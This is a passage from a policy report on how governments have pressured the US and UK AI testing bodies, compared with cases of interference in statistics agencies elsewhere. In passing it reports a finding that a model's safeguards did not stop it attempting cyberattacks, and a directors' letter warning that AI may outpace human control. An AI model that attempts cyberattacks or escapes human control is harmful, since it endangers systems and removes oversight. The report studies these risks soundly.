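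Coneval used to raise such objections itself. In July 2016 it publicly criticized INEGI for "irregular" changes in how it measured household income, after INEGI's new figures showed the incomes of poor Mexicans jumping by a third, according to El Universal (2016). INEGI now runs the survey and also uses it to measure poverty. Its figures may be as good as before, but Mexico has lost the public body best placed to challenge them.

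Under the amendment, the competition and telecoms regulators' work was to go to a new authority with technical and operational independence, according to Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025). The Wilson Center's *Mexico's 2024 Constitutional Reforms* had warned that abolishing the telecoms regulator could breach Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada. No such agreement protected INAI, which may be why its federal work went to a ministry instead.

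### Argentina's false inflation rate

Argentina's government took over its statistics institute, INDEC, without changing any law. INDEC was part of the economy ministry, and its main legal protection was a rule that kept survey responses secret. Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, wanted to know which shops INDEC's staff visited to record prices. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, refused to tell him. Early in 2007, an election year, the government replaced her.

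Official inflation then stayed close to 8% a year. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites between 2007 and 2011 and found that they rose by about 20% a year. Over four years, that is the difference between prices rising by about a third and doubling. The government had a financial motive to understate inflation as well as a political one, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official rate.

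In 2011 Moreno fined private consultancies for publishing higher inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whose parliamentary immunity protected them from fines, responded by publishing an average of the private figures each month. Some provincial statistics offices kept producing their own indices, and INDEC employees protested for years. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data, which it had never done to any country before. By then few people believed the official figure, but the government kept publishing it.

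INDEC recovered only after the Kirchners' party lost power in December 2015. The new government suspended the price index and replaced it in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November. INDEC's independence still depends largely on the restraint of whichever government is in power. In February 2026 its director, Marco Lavagna, resigned as President Javier Milei's government postponed an updated price index.

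### Congress stops paying for advice

The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995, had most of the features that helped agencies last in Lewis's data. A 1972 law created it, its director had a six-year term, and its board consisted of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. As part of the legislative branch, it was exempt from the White House's budget review.

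These protections kept the president out, but the office depended on Congress for its money. When the new Republican majority looked for savings, some members called the office's reports slow and said other bodies could do the same work. Some conservatives also remembered its doubts about Ronald Reagan's missile defense plan. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led an effort to save the office, and the House voted at one point to keep part of its funding, but the final budget paid only for closing it.

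Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House proposed $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. The Government Accountability Office has taken over some of the work. It tried out technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. A hostile majority could likewise cut off funding for an AI testing body under H.R. 9363 without repealing the law.

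### A dismissal over a jobs report

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the figures to make him look bad. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 the year before. The law gave her a four-year term but did not limit the president's power to dismiss her.

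The bureau routinely revises its estimates because many employers answer its survey late. Career staff compile the figures, and the commissioner sees them only once they are final. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, explained this publicly and condemned the dismissal. Several Republican senators asked what evidence Trump had.

McEntarfer's deputy took over, and the bureau kept publishing unwelcome figures. In September it announced that the economy had probably added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than previously estimated. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Economists of different political views called him unqualified, and the White House withdrew his name at the end of September. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist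 from the bureau.

Funding problems have damaged the bureau's statistics more visibly than the dismissal has. Even before August 2025, staff shortages had led it to stop collecting prices in a few cities and to estimate more of the missing prices. A government shutdown that autumn kept it from surveying households in October, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. Both problems made the statistics less reliable without requiring anyone to tamper with a figure.

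### Britain's budget without a forecast

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the economy and public finances so that chancellors, who run the Treasury, can't use flattering forecasts of their own. A 2011 law requires the OBR to publish forecasts at least twice a year, and a chancellor can dismiss the OBR's chair only if a committee of MPs agrees. But the law let the chancellor decide when to ask for a forecast.

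Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022 after a campaign against economic "orthodoxy". Her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, dismissed the Treasury's top civil servant within days. On 23 September he announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR had given him a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it in time for the announcement, as its chair later confirmed in a letter.

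Mel Stride, who led the MPs' committee and belonged to Truss's own party, had urged the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, to publish a forecast. After Kwarteng announced his borrowing plans without one, the pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and government bonds dropped so fast that the Bank of England had to step in to protect pension funds. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October and announced her own resignation six days later. The missing forecast was only one cause. Investors took it as a sign that the government didn't want anyone to check its sums, but they also disliked the borrowing itself, and many pension funds had made risky investments.

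The OBR published its next forecast on 17 November. In 2024 a new Labour government closed the gap with a law that lets the OBR produce an assessment on its own initiative if a chancellor announces very large permanent tax or spending changes without asking for one. The OBR damaged itself in November 2025, when it accidentally put its budget forecast online before the chancellor had given her speech. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned.

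### What the survivors had in common

| Body | Protection | Attacker and reason | Method | Defenders | Output since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INAI (Mexico) | Constitution | López Obrador and his party; cost, legitimacy | Vacant seats, then amendment | Former officials, business groups | Ministry handles federal appeals; fewer requests |
| Coneval (Mexico) | Weak; president replaced its director | The same | New director, then amendment | Research groups | INEGI measures poverty; some comparisons unclear |
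| INDEC (Argentina) | Secrecy rule | Kirchner governments; high inflation | New managers, fines for rivals | Staff, provinces, opposition, IMF | False for nine years, then rebuilt |
| Office of Technology Assessment (US) | Statute, two-party board | Republican Congress; savings | No budget | Houghton, scientists | Ended; auditors do part of the work |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics (US) | Fixed term, career staff | Trump; bad jobs figures | Dismissal | Beach, economists, some senators | Still unwelcome; gaps from lack of money |
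| OBR (UK) | Statute, MPs' veto on dismissal | Truss government; fast tax cuts | No request for a forecast | Investors, MPs | Back in two months; more power since 2024 |

The attackers' political strength seems to have mattered more than strong laws in determining which institutions survived. Mexico's constitution protected INAI, but López Obrador's coalition had just enough votes to change the constitution, and INAI no longer exists. Truss, by contrast, lost her own party's support within weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept publishing bad news even after the president had shown that he could dismiss its head. INDEC returned to publishing honest figures only after an election, so some of the apparent resilience is due to attackers losing power.

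The agencies that survived also had many users who needed their figures on a known date. Investors and the Federal Reserve wait for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, and US pensions rise with the bureau's price index. British investors noticed immediately when an expected forecast didn't appear. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, delivered each study when it was ready, and few people outside Congress were waiting for it. Most of INAI's users were individuals making separate requests, so they had little reason to act together.

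Outsiders could often produce rival figures too. In Argentina, these came from private economists, provincial statistics offices and Cavallo's supermarket prices. Payroll companies in the United States publish their own job estimates, and research institutes in Britain worked out the cost of Kwarteng's tax cuts. Rival figures didn't stop the interference in Argentina, but they kept most people from believing the official ones.

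Defenders from the attacker's own side helped but did not guarantee success. Beach and Stride were harder to dismiss as partisans than an opposition politician would have been. Houghton had the same advantage in 1995 but still lost.

An AI safety institute with a fixed publication schedule could build a similar audience, but outsiders would find it harder to produce rival figures. They need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whereas Cavallo could read prices on supermarket websites without asking anyone.

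## The US center from 2023 to 2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US center lost three directors and stopped publishing, although its staff seem to have kept testing models. The center's reports have never followed a schedule, and no pension or interest rate depends on them, so nobody waits for them the way investors wait for jobs reports. After President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, investors still expected a jobs report the next month, and they got one.

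### Founded without a vote in Congress

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days later. Congress had not voted on the institute, so the department could open it quickly, but a later president or commerce secretary could also rename, redirect or close it without a vote.

Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House and worked on the order. The center's close ties to a president are therefore not new, though it published its findings under Kelly.

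The institute couldn't require developers to hand over their models, so it had to persuade them to cooperate. On August 29, 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give it access to new models, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, an unsigned online reference. The timeline puts the institute's first joint evaluation with Britain, which tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November. The report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

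At the end of 2024, different bodies held the five levers of control. The Commerce Department chose the director, Congress set the budget, and the companies controlled access to their models. The institute was fairly free to design its tests and report the results, but only because nobody in government had tried to stop it.

### A new president and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department could run it under NIST's existing powers. Kelly left in February and later joined Anthropic. The US delegation that went with Vice President Vance to the Paris AI summit that month did not include the institute's technical staff.

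The administration was also cutting staff across the government. Longterm Wiki, another unsigned reference site, reports 73 layoffs across the whole of NIST but doesn't show how many were testers. The cuts fell mainly on recent hires, so the young institute was at more risk than NIST's older laboratories, whether or not anyone was targeting it.

Lutnick renamed the institute on June 3, 2025, and told it to focus on national security and competition with foreign developers. The next month, the administration used its AI Action Plan to direct the center to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate" (quoted in Khanna). These instructions changed what the center tested, which is the part of its work that elected leaders have the best claim to influence.

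The center survived all this by the definition Lewis used in his study of US agencies, because it stayed inside NIST and kept testing models. It published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models that September, and in November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The center found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but still behind the leading American ones. That may well have been right, but it was also what the administration wanted to hear. Because these findings were welcome, they don't show whether the center was free to publish unwelcome ones.

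### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, but he lasted only four days. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told a conservative news site that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork. They thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had changed direction.

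Other accounts attribute the decision to the White House. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that Burns lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also says the White House stepped in, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. (Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder also supports AI safety work.) Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

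The White House version is more plausible. Burns's career was public, so the department presumably knew about it when it hired him. It reversed itself within four days, probably after hearing from someone more powerful.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent three years at the non-profit MITRE, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Fall resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But in April the department's spokesman had simply called him the center's next director and praised his scientific leadership. Khanna wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had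 ousted both men, but he also wrote in the same letter that Fall resigned. Fall's departure is weak evidence of interference unless more comes out.

Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by November 8. In Mexico, López Obrador's government weakened the transparency institute by leaving seats empty. The American vacancy may have a more ordinary cause, since few good candidates would want a job with no fixed term that one predecessor had held for four days and another for three months.

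### The halt in publishing

The center gained better access to models in the spring of 2026, even as it lost a director. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month the department deleted the announcement from its website, as ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported. The department gave no explanation. Deleting the page didn't cancel the agreements, but outsiders lost the official account of what the companies had promised.

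On June 2 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. The order also set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. According to a letter by the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026), the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would run the process and decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. The NSA director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order therefore shifted some control over what the government tests and who sees the results toward security officials.

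A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, the instruction came amid fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center would keep testing and sharing results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman described the president's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort".

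CAISI still published some reports. It finished assessing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 8 and posted its main findings, including that the model's hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's new model didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. By November the center had stopped making its research public, ABC News reported.

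Both July reports were about Chinese models. The reason could be innocent, since anyone can download an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, and a report on it gives attackers little they couldn't find out themselves. But a report on a Chinese model also can't embarrass an American company.

Khanna cites reporting that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out censorship and propaganda, although the AI Action Plan had specifically asked for that work. Neither of the earlier explanations fits this change, because evidence that a Chinese chatbot repeats the party line would not help hackers or harm American developers. Diplomacy with Beijing or a shortage of staff might explain the omission, but both are guesses.

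Members of both parties objected in letters, though neither letter could force the center to start publishing again. Budd wrote on June 26, seven weeks before Khanna, and asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that, through its reports, the center helped researchers and warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He evidently thought the decision was up to the White House, since he addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only sent a copy to Lutnick, who was formally in charge of the center. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by September 1, the loss of the two directors, the deleted web page and the blocked reports.

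### Closer to the president

The center got its third name after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Because the order covered the whole executive branch, the new name is weak evidence of his view of the center.

The plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House, which became public on October 12, matters more. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to the president's AI decisions. Reuters also reported that Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center, which would have been around the time Burns lost his job. If that is right, Cairncross already had a claim to help run the center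 when he told it to stop publishing.

On November 8 ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement as the October plan, or a first step toward it. Two former government officials described the request anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House didn't answer specific questions and instead issued a statement citing the new Super Intelligence Force and a study of AI risks that Trump had requested from his council of science advisers.

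Supporters of the move say that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Their best evidence is the government's decision in June to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and Fall knew what the technology could do. Yet Transformer reports that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The center, housed inside NIST, may have been too far removed from these people for its test results to influence them.

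However, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two White House officials to help run the center about two months before that decision. Their involvement didn't give the center's findings much weight in June, and it hadn't brought a larger annual budget by November. An institute can also have a leader's attention and still publish, as the British institute does while its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

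### How small is the center?

Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which is its annual $10 million plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. The British institute has almost six times as much money, or eight times as much if the loan is left out, which implies a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. When the loan runs out, the center will have a third less to spend unless Congress makes up the difference.

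The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the center. If that comparison covers technical staff, the center has about 30, since the British institute has just over 100. This gap may have affected the results that companies report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit the British testers with finding several vulnerabilities and the American testers with none. The companies chose what to include, though, so this is a rough guide at best.

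The small budget is poor evidence of hostility from the Trump administration. According to Longterm Wiki, the institute's initial budget under Biden was also $10 million, and Biden requested $82.7 million for 2025. If the wiki is right, he wanted to give American testers roughly what British testers have now, and Congress didn't provide it. In 2026 a House spending ceiling limited what legislators could authorize to $20 million.

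### What caused the interference?

The administration has given a different reason for almost every step.

| Date | Event | Lever | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New name and mandate | What it tests | Past "censorship and regulations" |
| April 2026 | Burns removed | Appointments | Department changed direction |
| May 2026 | Page on company agreements deleted | Publication | None given |
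| June 2026 | Classified testing assigned to other agencies | What it tests, publication | Cybersecurity |
| June 2026 | Public reports paused | Publication | Security, while the new order took effect |
| July 2026 | Fall resigned | Appointments | Job was always temporary |
| October 2026 | Plan to transfer three officials | Appointments | Poor coordination with Commerce |

Hostility to experts explains less of this than one might expect. The administration kept the testing and put Fall, an experienced science administrator, and then Raman, a former engineering dean, in charge. A government that distrusted technical knowledge would probably have ended the testing or chosen a loyalist without scientific training. The classified work went to the NSA, which is full of specialists. Even Lutnick's attack on "censorship" came in a US Department of Commerce statement whose title promised a "Pro-Science"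 center. None of the official reasons from 2026 portrays the testers as a self-serving elite. General hostility to the civil service probably did some damage in 2025. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) names the gutting of agencies as one reason to doubt the administration's ability to oversee AI, but those cuts reached far beyond AI testing.

Burns's removal looks more like part of a quarrel with Anthropic than a response to worry about ties to AI companies in general. That worry would be reasonable, especially after Kelly had left for Anthropic. But Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models, was still the center's head of AI safety in July. The comparison with Christiano isn't perfect, because a director is more prominent than a member of staff. The administration could also have kept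 Burns away from tests of Anthropic's models, a common way to handle a conflict of interest. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time, which suggests that the government objected less to the company's technology than to its politics.

Industrial policy explains the 2025 mandate, with its focus on foreign competitors, and the reports on Chinese models. It explains the June pause less well. The week before the pause, OpenAI, the country's best-known developer, had publicly called for a stronger center, though a company can want a well-funded tester and still dislike a critical report. The administration also restricted Anthropic's exports that month, which also fits poorly with promoting American AI.

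Rivalry inside the administration best explains the events of June and October. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that Cairncross's office had proposed a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence, and that Commerce officials resisted. Some officials complained to the *Journal* that the June order gave a new group work that the center already did. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a further clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought Bessent was too involved in AI policy, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross was too slow. A rivalry like this would shift control of testing rather than end it, which is roughly what happened.

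People who sincerely feared Mythos might have wanted the same changes, so rivalry and security are hard to separate as motives. The best test is whether the officials silenced more than security required. The British institute's April report on Mythos Preview, one of the models behind the American fears, gave results without explaining how to carry out an attack. The center could have done the same. The pause was supposed to last only while the government carried out the June order, but five months later the reports had not returned. Security may have prompted the pause, but it doesn't adequately explain why the pause was so broad or lasted so long.

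Much of the evidence for rivalry comes from unnamed officials, who may be rivals themselves. They have reasons to tell reporters about a colleague's power grab and less reason to mention a shared dislike of experts. Even allowing for that, the record suggests that the conflict in 2026 was mainly a struggle for control, that the feud with Anthropic led to Burns's removal, and that industrial policy drove the new mandate in 2025.

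### Why removing a director was so easy

Central bank governors rarely lose their jobs as quickly as Burns did, partly because governments fear how investors would react. Trump backed away from firing Jerome Powell in April 2025 after markets fell. Investors had no reason to sell when the administration removed Burns a year later.

Better detection alone would not have protected the center. Newspapers reported Burns's removal within days, and the pause in publishing became public within a week of the June order. Exposure was almost certain, so officials who considered it at all must have expected it to do them little harm. So far they seem to have been right, since the most visible consequences were some critical articles and two letters from Congress.

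The longer-term damage is mostly to the center itself. It needs a director whom developers will trust with unreleased models, and the best candidates can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. After April 2026, they also have to consider that they could lose the job in its first week because a former employer is in a dispute with the president.

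## The UK institute's dependence on ministers, companies and Washington

The UK institute has no more legal protection than the US center, yet it has kept publishing under three prime ministers from two parties, probably mainly because none of them has wanted to silence it. But British support can't fully protect the institute. In September 2026 the White House interrupted its supply of new American models, and didn't need British permission to do so.

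### A unit inside the Cabinet Office

The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026. Andy Burnham became prime minister that month, promising major reform (Cavanaugh and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and broke up the department within days. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. At the end of November the institute's website still named the old department. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the old department had made sense because it brought related policies together. But no act of Parliament had created the institute, so Burnham could move it without amending a law.

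The institute's staff are civil servants, whose work ministers answer for in Parliament. A code with a legal basis requires civil servants to be honest and objective, so a minister who told the testers to write something false would be asking them to break it. But the code doesn't require anyone to publish, so a minister could withhold a report. Britain protects its official statistics better, because a 2007 law put them under an authority that reports to Parliament, but the institute's test reports don't count as official statistics.

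Ministers also control the institute's funding, which the institute put at £66 million a year in 2025. Parliament votes a budget for a whole department, which then divides it up, so a government could shrink the institute without a separate vote.

Pay is another weak point. The institute competes for staff with companies that pay far more than the civil service, and it adds a "technical talent allowance" to ordinary salaries. In 2025 its job advertisements offered the most senior researchers £145,000, about half of it from the allowance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though companies still pay more. A hostile minister could undo much of this by ending the allowance for new recruits, and could present this as a saving.

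Parliament's oversight has been patchy. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute and got no confirmation for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away at party conferences. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, complained to the director that public institutions shouldn't treat Parliament this way (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The upheaval in Whitehall that summer may explain the delay. But if ministers suppressed a report, committees like Byrne's would be among the few bodies able to ask about it, and they would need the institute's testers to attend.

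### What changed with the name

The government renamed the institute on February 14, 2025, three days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a new team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. It also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, saw this as a turn toward the use of advanced AI by the military and security services, which it considers a security risk in itself (*AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*).

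The institute's testing changed less than its new name suggests. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, assured Parliament that the institute would still study dangers from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*). The institute continued to test whether models could act on their own and to study how chatbots persuade people.

The timing suggests that ministers wanted a name the new American administration would accept, although they never said so. Even if that was their motive, they were changing what the institute tested, and there is no sign that they altered a finding. But the new name didn't bring lasting goodwill in Washington.

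### Seventeen days without new models

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was "not a bystander" in AI security. As evidence, the minister said the institute had been one of only a handful of organizations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, and the UK institute was not given access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a *Financial Times* report that similar American organizations received access, and adds that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security"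 (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

Three weeks later, on September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations the same day. Two days later, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. The request came from Sean Cairncross's office, which had also told the US center to stop publishing.

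A senior administration official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That worry is reasonable, because anyone with early access to a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software can look for ones that nobody has fixed. It is a weaker reason to make a close intelligence ally wait, since British testers could have looked for the same weaknesses at the same time. The official also said "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model, but even if the policy was old, it had not affected the institute this way before.

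Anthropic appears to have complied. According to Stan, it had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organizations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. But it had withheld the model more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, so either officials had asked earlier or Anthropic had acted out of caution. It had reason to be cautious after the Commerce Department's export restrictions in June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the White House was also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI declined to comment on the September request, so it is unclear whether it complied.

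On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to the newspaper's account, relayed in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied privately. The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

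Narayan may well deserve the credit, but the story flattered him and appeared the day before he gave a major speech. The reversal may have had other causes. The administration was becoming more willing to oversee developers anyway. Its new task force had said two days before the *Telegraph* story that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. American agencies may also have finished testing the September models by then. No American official has publicly explained the reversal.

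Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was longer, at 40 days from its launch to the news of the reversal. Even a 17-day gap could do a lot of damage, because thorough testing of a model can take the institute several weeks. Once a model is on general sale, British testers can pay to use it like anyone else, but only with its safeguards on and too late to warn the developer before release.

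The episode is evidence against the view that a good reputation protects testers. Developers had good reason to value the institute, which has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Yet when reporters asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the request, neither defended the institute's access. The companies were willing to work with British testers but not to argue publicly with their own government about it.

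### The adviser and the letter

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the center of government, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

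The taskforce runs the government's whole AI strategy, including the use of AI to promote growth. Someone with a role in both the taskforce and the institute can make sure that ministers hear about an alarming result, but she might also feel some pressure to present it in a way that suits the strategy. Still, the new arrangement separates the two jobs more than the old one did, when the person who oversaw the institute's technical work was also the prime minister's adviser.

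The director, Henry de Zoete, has an unusual background for someone populists might accuse of belonging to a liberal elite. He worked for the Conservative minister Michael Gove, ran digital campaigning for Vote Leave in the 2016 Brexit referendum, and advised Rishi Sunak on AI. A Labour government has kept him on.

On November 29 de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read two passages aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. In the first, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. In the second, they concluded,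 again with great uncertainty, that unless something changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to control it. They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

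Burnham then proposed four principles for an international agreement: humans should be able to intervene at every level, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check the developers' work, and AI should serve good ends (Byrne, 2026, in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The experts might even work inside the companies. His office published the letter that afternoon, minutes after issuing its own statement calling on other countries to keep humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

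Two senior civil servants signed a blunt warning, and the prime minister published it within a day. American testers couldn't have counted on that in November 2026. But the warning also helped Burnham. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the letter gave him a reason to act. A letter that embarrassed him would be better evidence of independence. If the directors had found a serious fault in a model that the government was about to use in hospitals, nothing would have obliged Burnham to read that letter to MPs.

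The letter also gives politicians who oppose Burnham's policy a new reason to attack his testers, because the policy now rests partly on the testers' judgment about the future. That judgment is much harder to check than a test score.

### Friends in the companies

At the 2023 summit where Sunak launched the institute, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models, and the arrangement is still voluntary. Britain has since signed memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that aren't legally binding and cover investment and the use of AI in public services as well as safety research. It signed the one with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute. A government that wants a company to invest in data centers may not welcome a harsh report on that company's latest model, even if the company never complains.

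Developers can delay a report by handing over a model late. The government has not published the detailed terms on which it gets models for testing, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may ask for cuts or hold a report back until the model launches, or whether OpenAI's usual right to approve early results applies to the institute. The institute seems to have become bolder. When it published its first results in May 2024, it used color names to hide the models' identities. By April 2026 it was naming Mythos Preview and describing what the model could do to a simulated company network.

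Companies have withheld more elsewhere. At the November hearing, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would really go along with the new principles. Burnham answered that he had spoken directly to them, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene.

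People also move between the institute and the companies. Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined the government. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He has still criticised the industry, at least since he left the institute. In October he told the *Guardian* that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

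Two people behind the institute have since taken roles at Anthropic. Sunak is a senior adviser to the company. The officials who reviewed his appointment found that he had met Anthropic once while in office, at a roundtable, and might have come across it at larger events. They saw no suggestion that he had made any decision in expectation of the job (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs a government research agency, has taken a global lobbying role. In a letter that the UK Parliament published, the chair of the Commons science committee expressed concern about Clifford's appointment and asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough.

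None of this shows that anyone weakened a test, but a populist can easily say that the people who set up the institute went on to work for one of the companies it monitors.

### What the parties have promised

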